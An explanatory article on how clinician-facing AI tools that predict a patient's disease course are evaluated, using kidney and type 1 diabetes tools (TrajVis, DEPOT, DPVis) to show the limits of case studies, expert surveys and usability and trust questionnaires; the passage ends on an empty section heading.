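# Evaluating whether clinicians can use and trust AI predictions of a patient's course: case studies and expert surveys

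## What trajectory predictions are and how experts are asked to judge them

A trajectory prediction is a computer model's forecast of how a patient's condition or risk will change over time. Medicine has long used scores that give a single number at one moment, such as the chance of developing heart disease within ten years. A trajectory prediction also describes the course, such as whether kidney function will hold steady or fall over several years, or whether an infected patient will develop sepsis (the body's life-threatening reaction to infection) within hours. Doctors and nurses, who remain responsible for the decision, see these forecasts in software called clinician-facing tools.

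Developers can measure a model's accuracy on old records without clinicians, but accuracy doesn't show whether a doctor can read the display, believes it and acts sensibly on it. Developers mostly study this by asking experts. They interview a few clinicians about what they need, build a tool, use it to walk one or more experts through patient records and hand out a questionnaire.

### A kidney patient with two possible pasts

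Mrs Hall, an invented patient, is 67 and has chronic kidney disease. Her doctor tracks her estimated glomerular filtration rate (eGFR), a measure of how much blood the kidneys filter per minute, calculated from a blood test. Her eGFR today is 38. A value that stays below 60 for three months counts as kidney disease, and most patients who start dialysis do so when their eGFR is below 15. The standard tool, the Kidney Failure Risk Equation, uses her age, sex and latest eGFR to estimate the probability that she will need dialysis or a transplant within two years and within five. A fuller version also uses the protein in her urine.

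Suppose Mrs Hall's predicted five-year risk of kidney failure is 4%. Sanchez, Diao and colleagues (2026), in *Laboratory Trajectories Improve Kidney Failure Risk Estimation*, list the actions that international guidelines tie to predicted risk: referral to a kidney specialist at a five-year risk of 3% or 5%, team-based care at a two-year risk of 10%, and planning for dialysis or a transplant at a two-year risk of 40%. Mrs Hall would meet the 3% cut-off for referral but not the 5% one.

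This patient's yearly eGFR readings could have been 41, 40, 39, 39, 38, or they could have been 62, 57, 51, 45, 38. The equation returns 4% either way because it doesn't use earlier readings. Most doctors would worry more about the steep decline, and the records of 270,009 Israeli adults with kidney disease support that concern. Sanchez and colleagues found that, among patients with similar current eGFR, those who later needed dialysis or a transplant had, as a group, seen their eGFR decline for years, often at an accelerating pace. The others had stayed stable or declined slowly.

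Adding those earlier readings to a model slightly improved its ranking of patients by two-year risk. Average precision measures, from 0 to 1, how well a model puts the patients who will have the event at the top of its ranking. It rose from 0.516 to 0.541 when eGFR was the only laboratory test, and from 0.582 to 0.585 with five laboratory tests. At the guideline cut-offs for five-year risk, the model with the earlier readings caught more of the patients whose kidneys later failed, but it often also flagged more of the patients whose kidneys did not fail.

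That model still outputs a probability for a fixed horizon. Feng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *From Static Risk to Dynamic Disease Trajectories*, distinguish "trajectory-aware prediction", where a model learns a risk that varies with time, from "trajectory modeling", where it learns a whole course that a user can query at any point. Both kinds of model exist for patients like Mrs Hall. *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (2026) describes AICare, a tool that draws predicted risk as a curve over the patient's visits and overlays the most influential indicators, such as haemoglobin or albumin. Clinicians can hover over any visit to see the exact risk and the values behind it. *ChronoMedicalWorld* (2026) presents a model that forecasts eGFR itself, year by year. Its developers built and tested it on 2,232 patients with at least five annual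 observations each. Mrs Hall's doctor would see predicted eGFR values such as 34, 30 and 27 for the next three years.

The form of the output affects what an expert can check. A doctor can compare a curve over past visits with the patient's chart, but she has nothing yet to compare with a prediction for the next three years.

### The models, and where the field stands

Disease-stage models divide an illness into a few states and estimate the probability of moving between them. A hidden Markov model infers the state from measurements because it can't be observed directly. *Analyzing Patient Trajectories With Artificial Intelligence* (Allam, Feuerriegel and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of alcoholism treatment, with states for abstinence, moderate drinking and heavy drinking. Group-based trajectory models sort patients by the shape of their course. *Trajectory analysis in clinical research*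 (D'Arrigo, Gori and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of kidney patients who stay stable for years, decline gradually or deteriorate rapidly. Neural networks don't use a short list of states or shapes. A recurrent network processes a health record visit by visit and keeps a running summary, which tends to lose distant events. A transformer processes the whole record at once and learns how much weight to give each past event. Some recent transformers are generative, meaning they produce possible continuations of a record. *Medical world models in healthcare* (Fan, Cong and colleagues, 2026) describes one called Delphi-2M, which was trained on data from 0.4 million participants in UK Biobank, a British research cohort, and tested on 1.9 million Danes without changing its parameters. It predicts the rates of more than 1,000 diseases and can generate synthetic health histories up to 20 years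 long.

There is far more research on building trajectory models than on whether they help in the clinic. *Evaluation of trajectory analysis for disease risk assessment* (Pollington, Denaxas and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 62 studies that used sequences of health-record events to find or predict disease, and none of them assessed clinical utility. The review excluded studies of how a known disease progresses, so it would not cover a model for Mrs Hall, but the pattern is probably still informative. Of the 48 studies that made predictions, half compared the trajectory model with a static one and 17 tested it on outside data. Thirty-one studies reported the area under the curve, which is the chance that a model ranks a random patient with the disease above a random patient without it. The median gain over the baselines chosen in each study was 4.2 percentage points, with a range from a loss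 of 2.3 to a gain of 33.

By July 2026, researchers' ambitions had grown more than the evidence. Fan and colleagues screened 1,455 records for studies of medical world models, which simulate how a patient's state evolves and, in the more advanced versions, how it would respond to treatment. Fourteen studies met their strict definition. They report that most work in the area is still retrospective, limited to one task or preclinical.

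The data also pose a problem that no choice of model removes, which is that the future in a health record "is not purely biological" (*Medical world models*, 2026). Mrs Hall's eGFR enters the record only when somebody orders the test, and a new drug may change its later course. A model trained on such records learns doctors' habits along with the disease. Even a good forecast can be scored as wrong, because if her doctor responds to a predicted fall and the treatment works, the fall never happens.

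### Asking the experts

Li, Liu and Tang (2024), in *TrajVis*, followed the usual order of evaluation with a tool for chronic kidney disease. They began with a requirement analysis, asking clinicians and data scientists which tasks they had and what the tool must do to support them. A kidney specialist might, for instance, want to see a patient's eGFR next to the dates on which their drugs changed. Sheng, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns of Human-AI Interfaces in Healthcare*, examined 43 papers on AI interfaces for health professionals and noticed that the reasons for certain recurring designs came mainly from the designers' own perspectives, so they also interviewed 12 health professionals.

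Developers next build a prototype, a working version of the tool. Li and colleagues filled theirs with synthetic patient records derived from two American data sources. Synthetic records protect privacy but may lack the gaps and oddities of a real chart. In a case study, an expert then uses the tool to work through one or a few patient records. For TrajVis, the expert was one nephrologist. Finally, in an expert survey, clinicians or machine-learning specialists who have seen or used the tool fill in a questionnaire.

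Some evaluations collect clinicians' opinions of a tool without observing them use it. Guppy, Bowles and colleagues (2024), in *Use of kidney trajectory charts as an adjunct to chronic kidney disease*, interviewed 27 Australian general practitioners, showed them charts of kidney function by percentile and asked how useful they thought the charts could be. Such interviews can uncover objections early and cheaply, but they record what doctors expect to do, which may differ from what they do when patients are waiting.

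The two professions in these surveys are good at judging different things. A clinician can tell whether a forecast is plausible (an eGFR that climbs from 20 back to 60 in a patient with long-standing disease would look wrong), whether the screen shows the information the decision requires, and whether the forecast arrives in time to affect that decision. But she can't tell from a handful of patients whether the probabilities are correct, because a five-year risk of 30% is compatible with any outcome in any one person. If the probabilities are correct, about 60 of 200 patients given that figure should reach kidney failure within five years, and checking this requires a large set of records.

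A machine-learning specialist can read that kind of result and ask whether the developers kept test patients apart from training patients, and what data the model used. Pollington and colleagues, for example, describe a cancer model whose performance fell when its developers removed the diagnosis codes from the last three months before diagnosis. Codes that late may only show that a doctor already suspected the disease. But the specialist cannot tell whether a nephrologist needs the forecast at all. Averaging both groups' ratings therefore mixes answers to different questions, and the small number of respondents is a separate problem.

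### Usability, trust and reliance

Usability is how easily and efficiently the intended users can do their tasks with a tool. *SUS* gives the three components of usability from the ISO 9241-11 standard: effectiveness (people complete their tasks), efficiency (they spend little effort on them) and satisfaction. All three depend on context, so a four-panel display may suit a half-hour kidney consultation but be useless on a night ward.

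*To Trust or Distrust AI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2024) treats trust as an attitude and uses the most common definition, from the engineers Lee and See, in which a user trusts a system when she expects it to help her reach her goals in a situation where she is uncertain and has something to lose. Reliance is the user's behaviour in response to the system's output, such as changing a decision to match it. Researchers can measure trust with a questionnaire, but they have to observe people's decisions to measure reliance.

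A clinician's trust in a prediction can easily differ from their reliance on it. A nephrologist might like Mrs Hall's risk curve, find it clear and give it top marks for trust, yet not rely on it at all and go on referring patients by their latest eGFR, as she did before. A junior doctor might think a sepsis forecast is mostly noise but still rely on it completely, ordering blood cultures and antibiotics each time it fires because hospital policy requires it or because he fears being blamed if he ignores the one alarm that was real.

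Patients need clinicians to rely on forecasts appropriately, which means following them when they are right and overriding them when they are wrong. Following a wrong forecast is over-reliance, and rejecting a right one is under-reliance. An agreement rate alone cannot distinguish these cases. If forecasts are right for 80 of 100 patients, a doctor who follows 80 forecasts may have made no errors, because the 20 she overrode were the wrong ones. But if the 20 she overrode were right, she also followed the 20 wrong ones and made 40 errors. Researchers need to know which forecasts were wrong to tell the difference, and for a patient's trajectory they may not find out until years later, after treatment has altered the course.

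### How the questionnaires are scored

The System Usability Scale has ten statements, and users rate their agreement with each from 1 to 5. Odd-numbered statements are favourable to the system, and each contributes the rating minus 1. Even-numbered statements are unfavourable, and each contributes 5 minus the rating. Adding the ten contributions and multiplying by 2.5 gives a score from 0 to 100. A clinician who gives every favourable statement a 4 and every unfavourable one a 2 earns 3 points per statement and scores 75, while one who gives all ten a 4 without reading them scores 50.

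System Usability Scale scores go up to 100 but are not percentages, and Brooke admits that he stretched the scale to 100 to get managers' attention. The average across systems is about 68, so a score of 70 is middling. *System Usability Scale Benchmarking for Digital Health Apps* (Hyzy, Bond and colleagues, 2022), which examined whether this benchmark carries over to health apps, gives the benchmark's standard deviation as 12.5, so a score of 80 is about one standard deviation above average.

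Brooke devised the System Usability Scale in the 1980s for office software and made it short enough to complete in the last minutes of a half-hour test session. It gives a stable measure of how people perceive a system with as few as 8 to 12 users, but its scores correlate only modestly with how well people perform their tasks. Brooke had earlier worked on decision support for doctors, where the main concern was whether people reached the right conclusion with little effort and few mistakes, and users' opinions were not a major factor. Evaluations of clinical forecasts that lead with a usability score are, in a sense, applying a measure designed for office software to a medical problem.

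The Task Load Index, which Sandra Hart developed at NASA in the 1980s, measures how demanding a task feels. According to NASA's manual, the overall score is a weighted average of ratings on mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, the user's own performance, effort and frustration. *Investigating the Task Load* (2025) sets out the procedure. The user first goes through all 15 possible pairs of the six scales, picking from each pair the one that contributed more to the load, and then rates each of the six from 0 to 100. The number of times a user picks a scale is its weight:

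score = (weight₁ × rating₁ + … + weight₆ × rating₆) / 15

Suppose a doctor rates mental demand 70, time pressure 60, effort 55, performance 30, frustration 40 and physical demand 5, with weights of 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0. The weighted sum is 855, which is divided by the total weight of 15 to give a score of 57. A plain average of the six ratings would be 43, so it matters whether a study used the weights. A higher score means more load and is therefore worse, whereas a higher score on the usability scale is better. A low score is ambiguous because a doctor who accepts every forecast without checking it will also feel little load.

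The most common instrument for measuring trust is a 12-item scale that Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000 for automation in general. Users answer each item from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"). Items 1 to 5 express distrust, and items 6 to 12 express trust. Some researchers reverse the five distrust items and average all twelve, while others report separate means for distrust and trust. A single average can hide differences between users. A clinician with a trust mean of 5 and a distrust mean of 4 gets an overall score of 4.6. A colleague with a trust mean of 4 and a distrust mean of 2.6 gets the same score, although the first clinician reported both more trust and more distrust.

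Scharowski and colleagues tested the scale on 1,485 Americans who watched videos of chatbots and self-driving cars behaving well or badly. Separate scores for trust and distrust fit the answers clearly better than a single score did, though one fit measure still missed the target the team had set. None of the participants used a medical tool, so this result applies to clinicians only by analogy. The team also argues that trust is desirable only when a system deserves it. That point applies to clinicians directly, so a high trust score for a poor forecast is a bad result.

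### From approval to benefit

Developers and hospitals can make five claims about a trajectory tool, and each needs evidence that the one before does not supply.

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| Experts approve of the tool | Interviews, case studies, surveys |
| Clinicians can use it | Intended users do realistic tasks unaided, with a record of errors and time |
| Clinicians rely on it appropriately | Decisions with and without the tool, on cases where researchers know which outputs are wrong |
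| It is safe | Monitoring for harm in real care, including harm to patients whom the tool missed or wrongly flagged |
| Patients benefit | Patient outcomes in ordinary care compared with a group treated without the tool, best of all in a randomised trial |

An expert who approves of Mrs Hall's forecast may have had a developer explain the panels, and a general practitioner using the same screen alone may misread it. Another doctor may read it correctly but be unable to recognise the patient for whom it is wrong. Even good judgement about individual forecasts does not establish the safety claim, that using the tool causes no unacceptable harm. For example, extra referrals lengthen the queue for a kidney clinic, which may delay care for a patient whose forecast nobody opened. The effectiveness claim, that patients do better under ordinary conditions of care because the tool is used, can fail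 even if the other claims hold. Mrs Hall's doctor may already have planned the referral, or there may be no treatment left to add.

The order reflects evidence rather than strict logic. A tool can be safe because everyone ignores it, and patients could in principle benefit from one that its users dislike, so neither a good nor a poor survey result settles whether patients benefit. Fan and colleagues ask for prospective evaluation at several centres, using clinically meaningful endpoints, before anyone makes the stronger claims. For Mrs Hall, such an endpoint might be the number of years she stays off dialysis.

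## A kidney disease tool tested by one nephrologist and a survey

TrajVis is a web application that shows doctors where a kidney patient stands on a map of how the disease tends to progress. Li and colleagues published it in the *Journal of the American Medical Informatics Association* in 2024. They evaluated it through a case study with one nephrologist and a survey of clinicians and data scientists. They wrote that these evaluations suggest TrajVis helps clinicians summarise records, find the factors behind a patient's risk and see the course of the disease, "overcoming the barriers of AI implementation in healthcare". That conclusion is much broader than the evidence, because both evaluations mainly collected expert approval. The map's accuracy also matters, since a doctor can find an inaccurate map clear.

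### How DEPOT builds the map

The map comes from a model called DEPOT (DisEase PrOgression Trajectory). Song, Liu and colleagues (2023, *DEPOT*) built it from the records of 79,434 patients with type 2 diabetes at Wake Forest Baptist Medical Center in North Carolina. The records cover 508,732 visits between 1993 and 2018. If Mrs Hall doesn't have type 2 diabetes, the map describes a different group of patients.

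DEPOT represents each visit as a separate point, so Mrs Hall, with five yearly appointments, would be five points. For each visit, the team used 18 routine clinical measurements, such as blood pressure, weight, eGFR, haemoglobin and cholesterol.

Song and colleagues first linked the visits in a network. For each visit, they found the 100 or so others whose patients were closest in age and kept a link only if the ages were within a month of each other. Mrs Hall's visit at 67 would therefore be linked to visits by other patients who were also 67, but not to her own visit at 66.

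Many visits lack some of the 18 measurements. The team filled each gap with the median value and marked it as missing, because missing values are informative. For example, a doctor who orders no kidney test may see no reason to worry about the kidneys. The time between a patient's visits is another input.

A neural network called GraphSAGE then gives each visit a position in a latent space, which is a space whose coordinates the network learns for itself and which have no clinical units. It does this in rounds. In each round, it updates its description of a visit using the visit's neighbours:

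new description = normalise(ReLU(W × average of the old descriptions of the visit and its neighbours))

W is a grid of learned weights, ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and normalising scales the result to length 1. Training adjusts W to place linked visits close together in the latent space and visits from elsewhere in the network far apart. Because the links depend only on age, age strongly influences the layout by design.

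The last step is to draw paths through the space with an algorithm called DDRTree, which fits a branching tree to the points. It keeps the branches short and close to the points while distorting the points' original positions as little as possible. Song and colleagues drew their tree from 10,000 visits by 8,402 patients and divided the visits into 30 groups along it. One branch held mostly younger people whose eGFR was already low, and the team called it high-risk. They called another branch, which held older people with healthy kidney function, low-risk.

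To place a new patient, DEPOT computes the position of each of her visits and maps it to the centre of the nearest known visits. A doctor could then see whether Mrs Hall's five points run along the high-risk branch. This forecast is less specific than a predicted eGFR of 34 next year. The method assumes that scattered visits by many people are samples from a few underlying disease courses, and it's possible that no patient in the data followed a whole branch.

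Song and colleagues describe DEPOT's prediction performance as superior, citing the correlation between age and eGFR on its tree. A correlation of −1 would mean that eGFR falls in perfect step with age. It was −0.89 for the visits used to build the tree and −0.91 for the other 498,732 visits, although on the high-risk branch it weakened from −0.87 to −0.61. But kidney function falls with age in most people, and the eGFR formula includes age, so the correlation would probably be strong even if DEPOT predicted poorly. It also can't show whether individual patients' eGFR later followed the branch where DEPOT placed them. To test that, researchers would have to hide the last few years of each patient's record, place the patient using the earlier visits, and compare the branch with the hidden eGFR values.

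The team also argues that the map must reflect real disease because patients with different cancers fall in different places on it, even though the model had no cancer data. However, the preprint's abstract reports that skin and genitourinary cancers are more common among high-risk patients, while its results section reports that they are more common on the low-risk branch.

### Four panels, one of them unfamiliar

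After their requirement analysis, Li and colleagues gave TrajVis four panels. The Patient View shows demographic and clinical information so that a doctor can take in Mrs Hall's record quickly. The Trajectory View shows DEPOT's paths through the latent space. The Clinical Indicator View plots measurements over time to help the doctor interpret DEPOT's predictions. For example, the doctor could see whether Mrs Hall's haemoglobin had fallen along with her eGFR. The Analysis View shows Mrs Hall's own progression.

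Doctors are used to reading charts of eGFR and blood pressure, and they can check a point on such a chart against the laboratory report. The Trajectory View, however, has axes without units, and nothing in the patient's notes corresponds to a position on it. An overall judgment of the application could easily hide problems with this panel.

Clinicians have trouble even with ordinary charts. *Usability of data integration and visualization software for multidisciplinary pediatric intensive care* describes a test in which clinicians tried ten tasks that involved following a child's course over time. They completed six of the seven tasks that required building a display from several measurements, but failed all three that required reading information off the finished display. They might well have called the software clear if a developer had sat beside them and pointed at the right line.

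### What the survey found

Arleo, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Reflections on interactive visualization of electronic health records*, introduced the journal issue in which TrajVis appeared. They report that the physicians and data scientists who took part found the tool "intuitive, helpful, and easy". Neither their summary nor the abstract by Li and colleagues includes the number of respondents, the proportion who were clinicians, the questions or any scores.

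Arleo and colleagues describe more demanding tests by other teams in the same issue. The developers of a display for chronic lung disease gave four German lung specialists tasks modelled on their daily work. The developers of MS Pattern Explorer, a tool for activity data from people with multiple sclerosis, measured how accurately 15 participants, split evenly among clinicians, data scientists and non-experts, completed their tasks. The participants read broad patterns fairly easily, but analyses that depended on choosing the right settings sometimes overwhelmed them. The developers could have missed this difficulty if they had only asked whether the tool was helpful.

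The mix of professions in a survey matters as much as the number of respondents. Suppose ten clinicians and ten data scientists rate the statement "The Trajectory View is easy to interpret" from 1 to 5, and the mean is 3.2 for clinicians and 4.6 for data scientists. The pooled mean of 3.9 looks like general approval but describes neither group. Many data scientists draw latent-space maps in their work, so they would probably find the panel easier to read. The clinicians' rating matters more because they would have to use the panel with patients.

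A pooled score also depends on the mix of respondents. With four clinicians and sixteen data scientists, the pooled score would be 4.3, even though neither group's average rating of the panel had changed. Developers should therefore report the two groups separately.

The clinicians' mean of 3.2 could come from very different sets of answers. If eight of the ten answered 3 and two answered 4, they are all lukewarm. But four might have answered 5 and six answered 2, which would mean that most of them struggle with a panel their colleagues like very much. With groups this small, developers can report every answer.

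Separate reporting is useful even when the groups agree. The intensive-care team rated how well users managed the ten tasks, and an average above 1 meant they needed little or no help. Physicians scored 1.4, nurses 1.3 and respiratory therapists 1.2. Readers can see from these separate scores that the software suited the three professions about equally.

### What one nephrologist's session can show

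If a nephrologist works through a record in TrajVis and interprets it sensibly, this shows that at least one suitable user can understand the display for at least one record. The specialist's comments may also expose mistakes that the developers would have missed.

But one success is weak evidence of how many other nephrologists would succeed. Suppose 90% of nephrologists can read a good display correctly and 45% can read a poor one. If the developers pick a nephrologist at random, a success is only twice as likely with the good display as with the poor one. A failure would be more informative, because it is 5.5 times as likely with the poor display (55%) as with the good one (10%). In practice, developers rarely pick at random. They tend to ask someone who is interested in the project, or even someone who helped build the tool, and that person is more likely to succeed whatever the display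 is like.

The session also does not show whether other kinds of doctor could use TrajVis. The decision about Mrs Hall is whether to refer her to a nephrologist, so her general practitioner is the one who most needs help. A nephrologist can use years of experience with similar patients to work out what a confusing display means, but a general practitioner may have only a handful of patients whose kidneys are failing.

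Success with one record also doesn't guarantee success with harder ones, such as a record in which eGFR drops sharply during a bout of pneumonia and then recovers, or one with no blood tests for three years. A developer who wants to demonstrate the four panels has good reason to choose a tidier record.

The most serious gap is how clinicians respond to wrong predictions. Suppose Mrs Hall's eGFR has fallen from 62 to 38 in four years, but DEPOT still places her on the low-risk branch. A careful doctor would notice the fall in the Clinical Indicator View and override the model. Another might put off the referral, assuming the model had already accounted for the fall. If the forecast in the session is sensible, the developers don't learn how the nephrologist would respond to a wrong one.

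### Patients who don't exist

Li and colleagues derived their synthetic records from the Wake Forest data warehouse and the Indiana Network for Patient Care, a research database. Such records are probably good enough to test whether users can find a panel or understand a label.

They are a weaker basis for judging the forecasts, particularly with this model. Because DEPOT uses the gaps in a record as evidence, a program that produces realistic eGFR values but places the gaps at random would give it meaningless signals. The nephrologist might not notice, because each value would look realistic.

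Nobody in the case study could check whether a forecast was correct, either, because a synthetic patient has no real outcome. With a real patient's old record, researchers can hide the last three years, ask the nephrologist what she expects and then reveal whether the patient started dialysis. Doing the same with a synthetic record would only compare the forecast with artificial data.

### Agreement with the existing equation

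Arleo and colleagues noted that TrajVis's trajectories led to conclusions consistent with the Kidney Failure Risk Equation. This agreement is some reassurance against gross errors, but it gives doctors no reason to adopt the tool. A tool that uses Mrs Hall's earlier readings should give a different forecast for each of her two possible pasts, so it must disagree with the equation about at least one of them. Its value lies in such disagreements, and researchers need patients' outcomes to find out which forecast is right.

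Li and colleagues call TrajVis complementary to the equation. *Artificial intelligence for precision nephrology*, a review of the field, says that routinely adding a new model to established tools would require evidence that it improves calibration, reclassification, performance in an analysis of the resulting decisions, or patient outcomes. Calibration is how closely predicted risks match the rates at which patients' kidneys fail. Reclassification here would mean moving patients to the correct side of a cut-off such as 5%. A nephrologist's session with synthetic records can't provide evidence of any of these improvements.

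Sanchez and colleagues improved on the equation in 2026 using simple summaries of past laboratory results, and the gain was largest where no urine protein measurement was available. A doctor can check such a summary against the chart, which is hard to do with a position in a latent space. Researchers would need to show that TrajVis's map adds something beyond both the equation and these simpler methods.

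### The barriers that remain

Sabanayagam, Banu and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence in chronic kidney disease management*, reviewed 41 articles and listed the barriers to using AI in kidney care. The technical barriers include poor or inaccessible data, inaccurate models and output that clinicians can't interpret. Hospitals also have to fit a tool into existing work, train its users, pay for it, obtain regulatory approval and settle who is liable when it is wrong.

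The evaluation of TrajVis offers some encouragement about interpretation. The evidence supports only the conclusion that one nephrologist could work with the tool and that a group of physicians and data scientists liked it. The evaluation doesn't test accuracy, because the patients were synthetic. It also can't show whether the tool fits into a clinic, because nobody had to open four panels during a real appointment. It doesn't address training, cost, approval or liability.

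Sabanayagam and colleagues nevertheless repeat the broader conclusion, writing that the application "helps clinicians summarize data, visualize progression, and identify risk factors". They mention the synthetic data but not the single nephrologist or the survey, and they omit the word "suggest", which Li and colleagues had used.

Earlier trials give reason for caution about assuming that a clear display will lead to better care. *Study protocol of the ALMA-CKD trial* summarises several trials of decision-support software for kidney disease, though none of the software was a trajectory map. In a 2011 American trial with 30 general practitioners and 248 patients, automatic alerts made no significant difference to the main outcomes. A 2018 trial covered 30 centres and 6,699 patients. All the centres had decision-support software, and 20 also had practice facilitation, which is hands-on help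 with changing how a practice works. Patients' eGFR fell more slowly at those 20 centres, but the centres were no better than the others at diagnosing kidney disease, avoiding painkillers that can harm the kidneys or prescribing the usual protective drugs, so it is unclear what slowed the decline. Many of the comparison centres had also dropped out when their record systems changed.

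## A diabetes progression tool judged by its own collaborators

DPVis is a visual tool for studying how diseases progress. The diabetes researchers who judged it had spent a year exploring real patient records with its developers, so they knew it far better than an expert can after a single case study. *DPVis* (Kwon, Anand and colleagues, 2019) presents their experiences as evidence that the tool is useful. But the year of shared work also made them part of the project, which makes their approval harder to interpret.

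Type 1 diabetes develops when the immune system destroys the cells in the pancreas that make insulin. Antibodies against these cells, called islet autoantibodies, often appear in the blood years before diagnosis. Doctors divide the disease's development into three stages, but a child in the first stage already has at least two kinds of autoantibody. The researchers wanted to know how children go from having none to having several. They had test results for three kinds: IAA, GADA and IA2A.

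### A model with three hidden states

DPVis displays the output of a hidden Markov model, which uses measurements from each visit to infer a patient's hidden state at that visit. Researchers choose the measurements and the number of states. Training then estimates how likely a patient in each state is to move to another, and how likely each test result is in each state.

A model might have three states called "none", "one" and "several", after the typical number of autoantibodies in each. Researchers can forbid some moves between states, for example so that children advance one state at a time and never go back. A child in "one" might have an 80% chance of staying there by the next visit and a 20% chance of moving to "several". The GADA test might be positive at 20% of visits in "one" and at 90% of visits in "several".

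Ella, an invented four-year-old, has had IAA for some time and was almost certainly in "one" at her last visit. Today her GADA test is positive. For each state, the model multiplies the chance that she is now in it by the chance of that result:

"one": 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16

"several": 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18

Dividing each number by their sum, 0.34, gives a probability of 47% for "one" and 53% for "several". A display that colours each visit by its most probable state would show "several", although the two states are almost equally probable. If her GADA test is positive again at the next visit, the probability of "several" at that visit rises to 88%.

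Researchers usually run these models on whole records, so later visits also affect the estimates for earlier ones. Ella's second positive test would raise the probability that she was already in "several" today from 53% to 75%. A researcher with her full record would therefore have a more certain estimate for today than her doctor could have had at the time.

### What the researchers saw

Kwon and colleagues used the records of 559 people from three studies that had followed children from birth. They trained models with 2 to 20 states on the three autoantibody results and kept the 11-state model, which best fitted data held back from training.

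DPVis has seven panels. The Feature Matrix has a column for each state and a row for each measurement, coloured from blue (low) to red (high), and users use it to interpret the states. The Pathway Waterfall plots every visit as a dot, with age running from left to right and a horizontal band for each state. Lines connect each child's dots, so when many children change state at about the same age, the lines form a thick vertical bundle. One participant compared the result to "Mardi Gras beads hanging on the wall". Another panel lists the children one by one and can replace each dot with a pie chart of the state probabilities, which for Ella's visit would be split almost in half.

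The researchers found that 221 children seemed to acquire several autoantibodies at once, 224 acquired IAA first, and 104 acquired GADA first. The other ten moved between these groups. Children in the IAA-first group tended to develop both autoantibodies and diabetes earlier than the rest. The researchers noticed 11 children who began and ended their records in a state without autoantibodies but still developed diabetes, at about age ten. They suspected either measurement errors or a form of the disease that their data didn't capture, and asked for more information.

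All 559 children eventually developed diabetes, so DPVis could describe their routes to the disease but not how often children on the same routes stay healthy, which a doctor would need to know to make a forecast. The study group later widened the analysis in *Progression of type 1 diabetes from latency to symptomatic disease*, which covers 643 participants with a diagnosis and 1,502 who had not received one during follow-up. Other researchers now build forecasting models. *Predictors of Transitions From GADA as the Initial Autoantibody to Multiple Autoantibodies* presents one that estimates when a child will develop several autoantibodies or reach the later stages, and suggests using it in national screening programmes.

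### Workshops with the developers at the controls

DPVis came out of a design study, in which visualisation researchers work with experts from another field to build a tool for a real problem in that field. The experts for DPVis belonged to the T1DI study group, which the diabetes charity JDRF and several universities and research centres set up in 2017. Between October 2018 and October 2019, the group held more than ten conference calls and four quarterly workshops in the United States and Europe.

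The workshops used pair analytics, in which one person operates the software while a subject expert interprets what appears. Two of the lead authors operated DPVis, and the clinical researchers explained the patterns and proposed hypotheses that the authors could explore on screen.

Arias-Hernández, Kaastra and colleagues introduced the method in *Pair Analytics* as a way to capture how people reason. Two people sharing a screen have to talk to each other, so they voice their reasoning more naturally than a lone user who has to remember to think aloud. Fisher and Kasik (2023), in *Pair Analytics in a Visual Analytics Context*, describe it as both a practical way to analyse data and a research method. Neither use requires the expert to be able to run the software, and a session can't show whether she could, because if a panel is hard to find, the developer opens it before she notices the difficulty.

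Kwon and colleagues then interviewed nine researchers who had taken an active part in the workshops. The interviews averaged about an hour and covered the tool's drawbacks and value. Five of the nine were practising doctors, and the others had trained in statistics, computer science or industrial engineering. Eight had at least ten years' experience of clinical or healthcare research, and the group already had some experience with hidden Markov models.

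### What they valued and where they struggled

The participants mainly valued the time they saved. One said that studying progression patterns was "definitely doable without DPVis, but not easy". Others liked seeing the whole group and single children at once, or assembling a group of patients without writing code. One described testing a pattern by removing one of the studies from the data and checking whether the pattern still appeared. Comments like this are more useful than a high usability score because they describe a task the tool makes easier.

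The collaborators took a long time to learn DPVis. One participant said that each view made sense but that they hadn't known where to look at first. Another said that users would need to learn something about hidden Markov models before starting, and a third warned that the display might mislead people who didn't know the algorithm. Some wanted statistical tests to confirm what they thought they saw, or wanted to define states themselves.

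The difficulty arises partly because DPVis users face uncertainty about the display, the model and the study data at the same time. The Feature Matrix shows averages, which can hide differences between children in the same state. In state 4, for example, the probability of having GADA was 0.56, so the state combined children with one autoantibody and children with two. The model's assignment of a visit to a state can also be uncertain, as with Ella, and users see this only if they open the pie charts.

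The study data have gaps that no display can fix. One participant called censoring a big issue, because researchers observe each child for only part of the time that matters. If a child develops IAA in March and GADA in September but has no visit between January and December, the record will show both appearing together. Some of the 221 children who seemed to acquire several autoantibodies at once could be such cases, and a user might mistake a gap between appointments for a distinct form of the disease.

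Kwon and colleagues recognise that any of these uncertainties can confuse clinicians and lead them to lose trust in the display or misread it. They report that the workshops overcame this problem, and all nine participants said they understood the tool in the end. Nobody tested their understanding, although the developers could easily have asked each participant to find, alone, all the children who developed GADA before IAA, and compared the answer with the correct list.

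### What the year gave and what it cost

Long collaboration improved DPVis. The developers first considered having users type searches in a query language, but learned that users could find the syntax difficult. They instead built a panel where users drag states into a sequence, and one participant said they loved the panel. The first version of the Feature Matrix had no gaps between its cells, which made rows and columns hard to tell apart, so the developers added gaps. A single round of requirement interviews might have missed these problems, because people often can't say what they need until they have something to try.

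The experts also brought real questions. The diabetes researchers were interested in the 11 children who developed diabetes with no autoantibody recorded at either the start or the end of their records, because these children didn't fit the current understanding of the disease. A developer preparing a demonstration would have had little reason to look for them.

The interviews are weak evidence of the tool's value, though. The participants had helped to shape DPVis and were using it for their own research, so they had reasons to want it to succeed. JDRF funded the work, and two of the paper's eight authors were diabetes researchers from the study group. The developers interviewed only active participants, so they would have missed anyone who had lost interest after the first workshop. Participants may also have softened their answers out of politeness towards the developers, an effect other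 researchers have measured in experiments.

Even if every participant was frank, their training limits what the interviews can show. The interviews support the claim that experienced researchers found DPVis useful after a year of workshops, with its developers beside them. A pediatrician using DPVis in a clinic would have neither the workshops nor the developers' help. Several participants still imagined using it in clinics. One wanted to show patients how their position on the Pathway Waterfall compared with other patients' paths, which would require a doctor to explain the display correctly to a worried family.

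### A cancer tool shown to its own project

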